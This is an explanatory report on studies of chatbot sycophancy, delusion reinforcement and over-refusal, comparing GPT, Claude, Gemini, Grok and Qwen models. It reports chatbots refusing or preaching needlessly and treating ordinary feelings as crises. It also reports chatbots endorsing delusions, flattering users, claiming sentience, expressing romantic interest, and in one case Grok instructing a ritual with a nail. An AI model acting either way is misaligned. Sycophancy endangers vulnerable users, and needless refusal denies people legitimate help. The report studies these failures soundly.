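| Share of replies | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
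|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional behaviour | 50.3% | 15.6% | 34.7 (27.7 to 41.6) |
| Relationship behaviour | 36.0% | 11.1% | 24.8 (18.6 to 29.7) |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 6.7% | under 1% | 6.2 (0 to 15.2) |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence (higher is better) | about 22% | 63.2% | 41.4 (25.1 to 54.1) |

The falls in delusional and relationship behaviour are large and well supported. The fall in facilitating harm is less certain, because only eight of the 18 participants contributed conversations to that comparison. All four differences kept the same direction when the researchers left out any one participant.

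GPT-4o was at some disadvantage in this comparison because most of the test came from conversations in which it had failed. Its original replies showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. Choosing the worst conversations would produce such a drop by itself, although Moore and colleagues suggest that the app's memory and instructions may also have made the original replies worse. Rerunning GPT-4o removes much of this bias, but the test still uses topics and users that had brought out its worst behaviour.

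The test used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the sycophantic April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew, so the comparison doesn't depend on that update. GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, showed delusional behaviour in about 32% of replies, a lower rate than GPT-4o's. Part of GPT-5.4's improvement therefore reversed an earlier decline.

GPT-5.4 still gave some alarming replies. When a user said he had promised to make the chatbot feel things, GPT-5.4 replied that this "may be the most important thing anyone has said to me". The smaller GPT-5.4 mini answered that it had no feelings in the human sense.

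DelusionEval included models from OpenAI and Google, and both companies helped to fund it, along with the US National Science Foundation. Google's models did badly, so its funding doesn't appear to have skewed the results in its favour, but OpenAI's model did well, and readers should consider that result with the company's funding in mind.

### Uneven results at other companies

DelusionEval also included Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen. The table shows how often selected models gave four kinds of reply, with GPT-5.4 for comparison.

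| Model | Endorsing a delusion | Misrepresenting itself as sentient | Expressing romantic interest | Discouraging self-harm (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 32.6% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
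| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 51.2% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning | 19.8% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

Newer and larger models were not always safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but expressed romantic interest just as often. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest of the three Claude models, expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.20 had the highest rate of every harmful behaviour in the table.

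The small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions or flirted, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the replies tested for that behaviour. A low rate of harmful replies therefore isn't enough, because a suicidal user might still get no help.

These percentages are based on GPT-5.1's judgments, which can be wrong. On earlier samples, it matched the majority of human annotators about 80% of the time. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51, or about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a hundred, that would account for most of GPT-5.4's 1.2% rate of endorsing delusions. Such errors couldn't explain the gap between 1.2% and Grok's 62.3%, but differences of a few points between Claude models may mean little.

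GPT-5.1 may also rate replies from its own family of models more favorably. Gemini, Claude and the others were further disadvantaged because they had to continue conversations in a style that came mostly from GPT-4o and that they might never have reached on their own.

### What long conversations do

To test the effect of conversation length, Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversation before the usual 20. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the usual 20 messages and 41.1% of the time with 350 more. Only long conversations had 350 earlier messages to add, so the two figures come from somewhat different sets of conversations, and the longer ones may have been harder to handle.

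Length seems to weaken the model's safeguards even when its earlier replies contain no more bad examples than usual. Because a chatbot might simply copy its earlier bad replies, the researchers estimated the effect of length after accounting for how often the same behaviour had already appeared. Every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6, and lowered the rate at which the chatbot discouraged harm by about 4 points.

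*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, also varied the conversation history. According to 404 Media, the researchers wrote a conversation with a user who believes that reality is a computer simulation, then tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. For each test message, they defined what counted as a failure, such as returning a user's romantic feelings or confirming that his reflection was a malevolent being. They graded 200 test cases by hand. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk and the lowest safety scores, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

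In one reply, described in PC Gamer's *Grok 4.1 instructed the user to drive an iron nail*, Grok told the user to drive the nail through a mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. Nicholls called such reinforcement "a preventable alignment failure". Some models handled the same conversation more safely, which supports his claim. But every test case came from a single simulated history, and the study had not yet been peer-reviewed when PC Gamer wrote about it.

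*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer timescale and found large differences in how soon models detected signs of a problem. It tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The fictional user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and his odd experiences gradually become a delusion that involves the AI itself. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat his experiences as a possible mental health problem.

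| Model | First day it raised a possible mental health problem | Days on which it advised the user to limit or stop using chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | 0 |

The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem sooner than GPT-4o but never suggested that the user take a break from them. GPT-5.1 offered a lot of support and presented itself as the user's helper. This might be right for someone who is only lonely, but it is risky when the chatbot has become part of the delusion. The researchers also criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for the opposite, treating early and mild experiences as an illness too soon.

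The students agreed fairly well on when models recognised the problem. They did not at first agree as well on whether a model had told the user to step away, so the researchers defined that category more strictly and coded the replies again. Each model also had only one conversation, in which the user's messages followed a fixed script whatever the model wrote. A second script could easily change when a model recognised the problem by several days, though it would be less likely to close a gap of two weeks.

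### Testing interventions directly

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) changed what a model did before replying and measured the effect. They created 30 fictional users from 40 real cases of delusions that chatbots had reinforced, and had a language model play them. Each user held matching 16-turn conversations with and without a delusion. In both, the user's distress rose from none to thoughts of suicide, self-harm or violence. In total, the study covered six models and 4,200 conversations.

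Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61%. The delusion also made some models much less likely to offer help. During the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed users toward help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one.

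These models did detect the distress. When the researchers told them to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the most dangerous turns, with or without a delusion. If the woman who feels her family would be better off without her also believed that her death would complete a spiritual mission, such a model might detect her despair and still praise the mission.

The researchers then tried seven changes on the four weaker models. Asking a model to assess distress first cut the odds of a more harmful reply by almost two-thirds in ordinary conversations, to 0.36 times their previous level. In delusional conversations the benefit disappeared, because the delusion multiplied this figure by 2.69:

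0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97

Models did best when they checked for a delusion and then wrote themselves advice on how to respond. This was the only change that significantly reduced how often they confirmed delusions. Checking for a delusion without writing advice, or adding a permanent safety instruction, had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Advice without any check didn't increase offers of help.

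The best method still relied on a poor detector. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were distressed but not delusional. A company could use a separate, better classifier, but the study didn't test one.

Having the model summarize the conversation before replying cut the odds that it offered help by 39%, perhaps because it restated the delusion in its summary. OpenAI's safety summaries serve a different purpose, but the result is still a good reason to check that they never present a user's delusion as fact.

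*Lost in Delusion* also offers some evidence that a chatbot can be kind without being harmful. In delusional conversations, models that kept accepting the user's false premises became less likely to offer help (a correlation of -0.44). Sympathy for the user's feelings was also associated with fewer offers of help, but the association was equally strong with and without a delusion, so it doesn't explain why delusions made the models so much less safe. GPT-5.5 was about as safe as Claude Haiku 4.5 and less dismissive of users' emotions, although human and LLM ratings of dismissiveness agreed only weakly.

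Agreement was much better on safety, and the researchers reached the same conclusions with two other judge models. The main weakness of the intervention tests is that the simulated user reacts to each reply, so one helpful answer can change the rest of the conversation. The results therefore combine the effect of the instruction with the effect of the calmer conversation that followed. This may not matter much to a developer, since a real user would react too.

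*AI Psychosis* (2026) supports the general approach. When researchers gave a model a running score of how delusional the user's language had become, the escalation they had seen in other conversations weakened substantially. The evidence for both methods is experimental, and neither study shows that a company has used them in a commercial chatbot.

### Why the studies can't single out one safeguard

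Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, OpenAI changed the underlying model, the reward against sycophancy, safe-completion training and the clinicians' guidance, so comparing the two models measures only the combined effect of these changes. Outsiders can't separate the effects of the app's safeguards either. *Lost in Delusion* can separate the effects of its interventions, but it tested them only on open models, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 already did so well that there was little to improve.

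The choice of simulated user can also change how safe a model appears, so a company could pick whichever test made its chatbot look best. Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 did well with his own fictional users, although it had done badly on Spiral-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4 also failed to recognise the growing delusion in Sterna and colleagues' 30-day script.

Simulated users sometimes do things no person would. In the Princeton audit, Kimi K2, playing the user, agreed to call a crisis line, then kept typing to GPT-5 from an ambulance and a hospital. GPT-5 went along with this, which the researchers took as a sign that it had a poor grasp of reality. But the exchange also makes GPT-5 look more successful, because a real person might have ignored its advice to call.

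The finding that GPT-4o was worse than its successors is much more secure than any single score, because it appeared whether the tests used Kimi K2, real chat logs or a fixed script, and with both human and model graders. The rankings of the other companies are less certain. GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model in these studies, so the results don't extend to GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI could make the effect of individual measures much easier to test. If it gave researchers the versions of GPT-5 Instant from just before and just after the October update, they could run the same conversations through both and have clinicians grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. To test the router, researchers would need a version of the app that lets them turn the router off and records which model wrote each reply.

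## Coldness, over-refusal and users' complaints

Most tests of harmful warmth count bad replies, so a chatbot can do well on them by being curt, evasive or alarmist. Since August 2025, many users have complained that ChatGPT has become like this. OpenAI responded with a series of friendlier models, and its chief executive admitted that the company's caution had made ChatGPT worse for many people.

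### Four ways to be too careful

The most obvious drawback is a colder tone. The chatbot's replies become shorter and no longer acknowledge what the user feels, though they may still be accurate. If a woman says her family would be better off without her and gets only a helpline number, she may decide she was wrong to mention it, and may then say less to the next person who asks how she is.

Over-refusal deprives people of help. A widow who wants to know whether her husband suffered might get no answer and look for one on a forum that encourages suicide. This does the most harm to people with few alternatives. An article from the University of Michigan describes Anthropic's analysis of people who asked Claude for personal advice. Health and wellness was the most common subject, at 27%, and some users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't afford professional help, so advising them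 to see a therapist is of little use.

Chatbots can also show crisis messages to people who aren't in a crisis. A student who writes that he nearly died of embarrassment in a seminar doesn't need a suicide hotline. One such mistake does little harm, but if the chatbot responds this way whenever he mentions a bad day, he may stop telling it how he feels, which would make real danger harder to detect later.

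The fourth drawback is treating ordinary feelings as illness. If a man cries every evening in the month after his mother's death and a chatbot suggests that this may be a symptom of depression, he might start to worry about his grief. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a similar mistake in Sterna and colleagues' 30-day script.

These problems don't always occur together. A chatbot can refuse gently, and it can treat a user as ill in affectionate language. Making it friendlier may therefore fix the first problem but leave the other three unchanged, or even make the last one worse.

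### The backlash to GPT-5

On 4 August 2025, shortly before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon stop giving verdicts on important personal decisions. If a user asked whether she should break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons. This protects her from a sycophantic model telling her to leave based only on her side of a quarrel, but it would be a poor response if she had just written that he hits her.

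OpenAI then replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, relayed the argument that ChatGPT ought to be more careful with questions about people's lives, but that someone who already relied on it for such advice could experience the sudden change as a loss.

Many users were angry about GPT-5. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, reports that people used to GPT-4o's praise found the new model "cold" and its answers short. OpenAI responded by restoring GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025). Tangermann writes that Altman announced the return just over 24 hours after OpenAI had said it would retire its older models, while a Gizmodo report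 quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* dates the announcement to Sunday 10 August, after 72 hours of protest.

Flattery doesn't fully explain why people become attached to a model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a "funeral" in San Francisco on 2 August, where about 200 people mourned Claude 3 models that Anthropic had shut down. One speaker suggested that everything they had become might be "downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet". Some guests may have been half joking, but they evidently missed the models' particular voice, and Claude 3 did not have GPT-4o's reputation for sycophancy.

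OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier in mid-August. In its announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, the company promised "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Users complained about the new version too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. Some had evidently liked the plainer GPT-5, so no single default tone would please everyone.

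The claim about sycophancy was also narrower than it sounded. The version of GPT-5 that failed so often on OpenAI's later mental health test dates from 15 August, the day Altman was promoting the friendlier update. The change of tone may be unrelated to these failures, but outsiders can't tell without a score for the version from a week earlier.

### Altman's statement in October

On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful with mental health issues. He acknowledged that this made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*. He said OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult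 users* (2025) reports that the company planned to give ChatGPT more personality and let it fulfil requests it had previously blocked.

Sherwood News reports that Senator Josh Hawley replied by asking, sarcastically, whether ChatGPT had been recommending that children harm themselves because it was restrictive. Altman could still be right, because a chatbot can be too strict and too lax at the same time, as ChatGPT was in the study that 404 Media described.

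Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated the problem was harder to assess because he gave no figures. Thirteen days later, the company published test results showing that the retrained model had improved greatly but still failed in some cases.

A suicidal user may suffer most from a cold reply or a refusal, although his statement implied that caution mainly burdens healthy users and benefits the unwell. Users also do not divide neatly into these two groups, because someone with no history of mental illness can stop sleeping, become manic and start treating the chatbot as a prophet within a few weeks.

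### Claude's long-conversation reminders

Anthropic faced complaints in 2025 about instructions that its system gave Claude during long conversations. Users could read the instructions in the written reasoning that Claude shows them. According to a critical essay in UX Magazine, Claude was told to stop acknowledging the user's ideas as valuable, to look for flaws in them, to watch for symptoms of mental illness, and to replace enthusiasm with cold "objectivity". The essay calls this "dehumanizing surveillance".

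Chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, so Anthropic had good reason to worry about them. But length is a poor guide to who is in danger. A novelist writing her twentieth chapter and a man who finds messages in number plates may both have written 200 messages. If one in 100 long conversations involved a delusion, 99 of every 100 reminders would make Claude more suspicious of a user who had no delusion.

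According to the essay, such mechanisms should work in the background. This would spare users the insult of reading that Claude is checking them for symptoms, but it would also leave them with no explanation for a sudden change of tone, which upset many ChatGPT users when OpenAI's router switched their model.

In its December 2025 post on wellbeing, Anthropic says that when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, Claude should respond with "care and compassion" and point to human support where possible. The company's tests in this area include harmless requests, which can show whether a model treats every mention of suicide as an emergency.

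A chatbot's unwanted concern for a user's welfare may not come from a safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Claude had been telling people to go to sleep when they hadn't asked for advice. One explanation it quotes is that a model can only refer to a limited amount of text at once, and may start to produce closing phrases such as "good night" as a conversation approaches that limit. This is a hypothesis that Anthropic would have to investigate to confirm, but it shows why complaints about an overprotective chatbot are weak evidence about the cause. If the explanation is right, loosening the safety rules wouldn't stop the bedtime advice.

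### Replacing and retiring GPT-4o

Over the following months, OpenAI tried to give newer models the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some users had said that they preferred the old model's warmth, and others that they needed more time to move creative work to a new model. In response, OpenAI changed the models' personality and let users choose a style, such as "Friendly", or adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. The first of these models, GPT-5.1 Instant, did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of mental health and emotional reliance.

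On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the improvements were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates GPT-4o's following, because only subscribers could choose the model. If one user in 20 subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% is 100,000 people.

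The people still using GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it were probably among those most attached to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had grown attached to the model. OpenAI acknowledged that losing it would be "frustrating" for some users. That word may fit a designer who liked the model's ideas, but someone who had confided in it every night for a year might grieve for it, even if the attachment had also kept them from seeing friends. Ending a harmful attachment abruptly can do harm too, especially if the person has nobody else to talk to.

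OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice this time, after giving none in August. According to OpenAI, business customers could keep using GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Users who switched to GPT-5.1 had to switch again when OpenAI removed it on 11 March, four months after its release.

The retirement removed a riskier model for most users, but it may have left some others less protected. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to outside developers through its API, and Willison had predicted in August that a small but determined group of users might move to other companies' apps to keep using it. ChatGPT's safeguards don't apply in those apps, and GPT-4o behaved considerably worse through the API in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues.

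### Fewer lectures in 2026

OpenAI's announcement of the retirement also promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Its release notes record five changes to the tone of ChatGPT's fast models in about four months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change announced |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more conversational personality that adapts better to context |
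| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more "measured and grounded" tone |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless refusals, caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasing phrases, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural conversation, with fewer overlong or bullet-heavy replies |

The 16 March change matters for emotional reliance as well as style, because a reply that ends on a teaser gives a lonely user another reason to keep chatting.

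The most direct response to complaints was OpenAI's release of a new model on 3 March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, and that it could sound "cringe" or make unwarranted assumptions about a user's emotions. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, wrote that the new model should answer "without treating every query as a mental health crisis".

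OpenAI published answers from both models to show the difference. In one example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first explains at length why it won't help anyone hit a real target, then gets to the physics. GPT-5.3 Instant agrees to help and asks about the bow, the arrow and the wind.

In another example, a user asks why he can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant opens with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." He never suggested that he was broken. The reply treats a fairly ordinary complaint about dating as a cry for help, so the fault was misplaced warmth rather than coldness.

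GPT-5.3 Instant's improved answer drops the therapist-like opening line but still flatters the user. It says that dating in San Francisco is harder for "high-quality people" who are thoughtful and emotionally deep. It then says that he tends to want authenticity and depth, which invites him to count himself among them. It also assures him that his difficulty is "not a personal failure". OpenAI presented this answer as an example of better tone, but it could reasonably score poorly on a test for sycophancy.

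The company doesn't say how much refusals fell, although the same post gives four figures for the reduction in false statements, including 26.8% on difficult questions when the model can search the web. It also says that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks. None of the post's examples involves a sensitive conversation, so they can't show whether the new model also became less preachy with someone who is grieving. The new model's scores on OpenAI's self-harm tests fell slightly.

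GPT-5.2 gave a different impression in the test by Stamatis and colleagues, where it answered every very-low-risk question about suicide directly. But the model ran without the ChatGPT app's instructions, and a model can answer a question directly after two paragraphs of the unwanted caution that users often complained about.

### Refusals and disclaimers in DelusionEval

Moore and colleagues also ran an automatic classifier over replies from DelusionEval. It labelled 5.4% of the replies as refusals, 88.1% as normal, and 6.5% as disclaimers, in which a model answers but adds a caveat. These figures may describe only part of the data. They cover 5,943 replies, about as many as one model would write on the whole test, but the researchers tried 18 combinations of model and setting.

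Most refusals and disclaimers concerned what the model was able to do:

| Type of reply | About ability | About ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 253 | 65 |
| Disclaimer | 352 | 37 |

A chatbot that tells a user it can't visit her at night, or that it has no feelings to hurt, would probably count as citing its abilities. This information is useful to a user who believes the chatbot loves her. Only 65 replies, about 1% of the total, were refusals on ethical grounds, which are what people usually mean when they call a chatbot preachy.

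The caution also appeared most often where one might want it. Disclaimers were most common in conversations that the researchers had chosen because the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion (22.2%) or attributed great significance to the user or their ideas (16.3%). Refusals were most common in conversations with metaphysical themes (18.4%), then in those where the chatbot had validated a user's feelings about self-harm (13.6%). A refusal in the last group could still be a mistake, because someone who feels like hurting themselves needs a caring reply, even if the chatbot should not endorse the feeling.

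These figures are weak evidence about over-refusal in ordinary use. Every conversation in DelusionEval comes from a chat in which something had gone wrong, so a caveat was often justified. Measuring needless caution requires conversations in which a plain, kind answer would be best, such as a student's worries about an exam or a widow's memories of her husband. A developer could pair each of these with a similar conversation in which the user is in danger, so that a model that offered everyone a helpline would do badly on half of the test. The developer could then count how often the model was too cautious and how often it was not cautious enough.

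### Affirming a person without affirming a delusion

DelusionEval is more informative about whether a model has to become cold to become safer. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the rate of endorsing delusions fell from 36.7% to 1.2%, a drop of 97%. The rate of positive affirmation (praise and encouragement) fell from 88.6% to 61.7%, a drop of 30%. Percentages near the top of the scale can make a decline look small, but the contrast is just as clear in odds, which correct for this. The odds of endorsing a delusion fell almost fiftyfold, compared with about fivefold for affirmation.

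Other models support the idea that the two can come apart:

| Model | Positive affirmation | Expressing friendship | Endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 24.8% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 42.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 40.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8% | 38.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 9.8% | 9.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4 affirmed users about equally often, but GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions 15 times as often. The small Qwen model affirmed users half as often as GPT-5.4 but still endorsed more delusions. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed friendship nearly as often as GPT-4o but endorsed delusions a third as often. So less affirmation doesn't guarantee safety, and a model can be fairly encouraging without endorsing a delusion, such as the belief that number plates contain messages.

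The separation is only partial, though, because GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of affirmation in the table and also endorsed the most delusions. Each behaviour was also measured on its own set of conversations, chosen because the original chatbot had shown that behaviour. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 encouraged and corrected the same person in the same reply, as a good answer to the man with the number plates would have to.

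Affirmation is an imperfect measure of warmth. Moore and colleagues classify it as a form of sycophancy, but one of their examples is a reply congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety, which almost anyone would consider appropriate. The same label can cover praise for a disastrous business plan. It also leaves out much of what people mean by warmth, such as patience, remembering what matters to someone, or asking a good question, so a model could praise every message and still feel mechanical.

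By another measure in the same test, GPT-5.4 did become more distant. It expressed friendship in 10.2% of replies, compared with 42.1% for GPT-4o. Someone who used GPT-4o as a companion would probably notice this more than the decline in praise. The change might help a student who skips his friends' birthdays to chat, but sadden a housebound man who has no friends.

GPT-5.4 is also no longer the current model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that GPT-6 began to replace earlier models in ordinary chats on 7 October 2026, and DelusionEval did not test GPT-6.

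### Comfort and discomfort in good support

People who defend warm chatbots often describe being helped by them. During the backlash of August 2025, one Reddit user wrote that an older model, GPT-4.5, had been their only friend, had helped them through flashbacks and had given them strength when homelessness overwhelmed them. This account can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but it isn't evidence of delusion or dependence either. The user may well have been isolated before they started using the chatbot. For someone in that position, a curt reply with a list of services could be worse than a warm one.

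Clinicians have good reasons to doubt that comfort always helps. Exposure therapy is deliberately unpleasant, because patients gradually face what they fear. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder often ask relatives to stop giving repeated reassurance, because the relief is brief and strengthens the urge to ask again. A chatbot that repeatedly reassures a man with the disorder that he has locked the door may help keep him ill.

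This argument doesn't justify everything users disliked about GPT-5. A therapist usually listens to a patient for some time before challenging them, has a specific purpose for the challenge, and helps with the distress that follows. Short answers and generic warnings cause discomfort without that listening, purpose or help. When a user has a delusion, the two sides may therefore want much the same reply, one that takes the user's fear seriously but disagrees with their explanation for it. Ibrahim and colleagues made a similar suggestion, to train models on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

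The conflict is harder to resolve when users rely on a chatbot emotionally, because the comfort itself can harm them. The student values his evening chats because ChatGPT always sounds pleased to hear from him, and that is also why he no longer calls his friends. A chatbot that encourages him to see them will sometimes disappoint him, and if he can choose its manner, he may make it warmer again. OpenAI's style settings are a sensible way to handle ordinary differences in taste, such as between an engineer who wants brief answers and a writer who wants encouragement. They are less suitable for the student, because the users most likely to choose the warmest setting probably include those it could harm.

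## What is known about effects on people

Tests of a chatbot's replies don't measure what users do next. A woman who feels her family would be better off without her might receive a kind reply and a crisis line number, then call the line, talk to her sister, or close the app and tell nobody.

To find out whether harm fell, researchers would have to measure what happens to people. Of the outcomes that matter most, experiments with volunteers have measured loneliness, dependence on the chatbot, and willingness to seek help from other people. The others, self-harm and psychiatric crises such as a hospital admission for mania, are too rare to study this way, and it would be unethical to try to provoke them in an experiment.

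NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suicide that a correct reply from ChatGPT did not prevent. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died in February 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her parents, best friend and human therapist didn't know how serious her condition was. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that AI tools "do not connect at-risk people to the right type of interventions", by which she meant a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

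### Time spent, loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the first large trial in March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

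At the end of the month, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Average loneliness fell very slightly over the trial. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes of the fall, such as holidays or the season.

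The researchers randomised the voice, and the more engaging one did not make people more dependent. At equal amounts of use, dependence was slightly lower with the engaging voice than with text (by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5) or the neutral voice (by 0.07). These advantages faded among heavy users. Adjusting for time may also make the engaging voice look safer than it is, because the adjustment hides any harm the voice does by keeping people talking. People talked to it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text.

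The trial gives developers some reason to try break reminders and time limits, but it doesn't show that they work. It also included hardly anyone who spends whole evenings on ChatGPT, since its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. This gap matters because *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of more than 3 million conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

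### Agreement and relationships with other people

Later experiments varied how much the chatbot agreed with people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reported three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

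The table shows how far people who got the sycophantic replies differed from those who got the critical ones, on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
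| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, willingness to apologise or make amends was about 10% lower with the sycophantic model. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

A friendly tone made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling people that a reply came from an AI. Making a chatbot colder, or reminding users that it isn't human, would therefore do little about this harm if the chatbot kept agreeing with them. This is encouraging for developers who want a chatbot to be both warm and honest. But people read only one reply in the experiment that varied the tone, and a friendly tone might have more influence over months.

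The main weakness is that the live experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a harshly critical one. According to the preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers told the first to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the second to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No company would release the second chatbot, so the measured gap combines the effects of flattery and harsh criticism. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so some participants may have felt pushed to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

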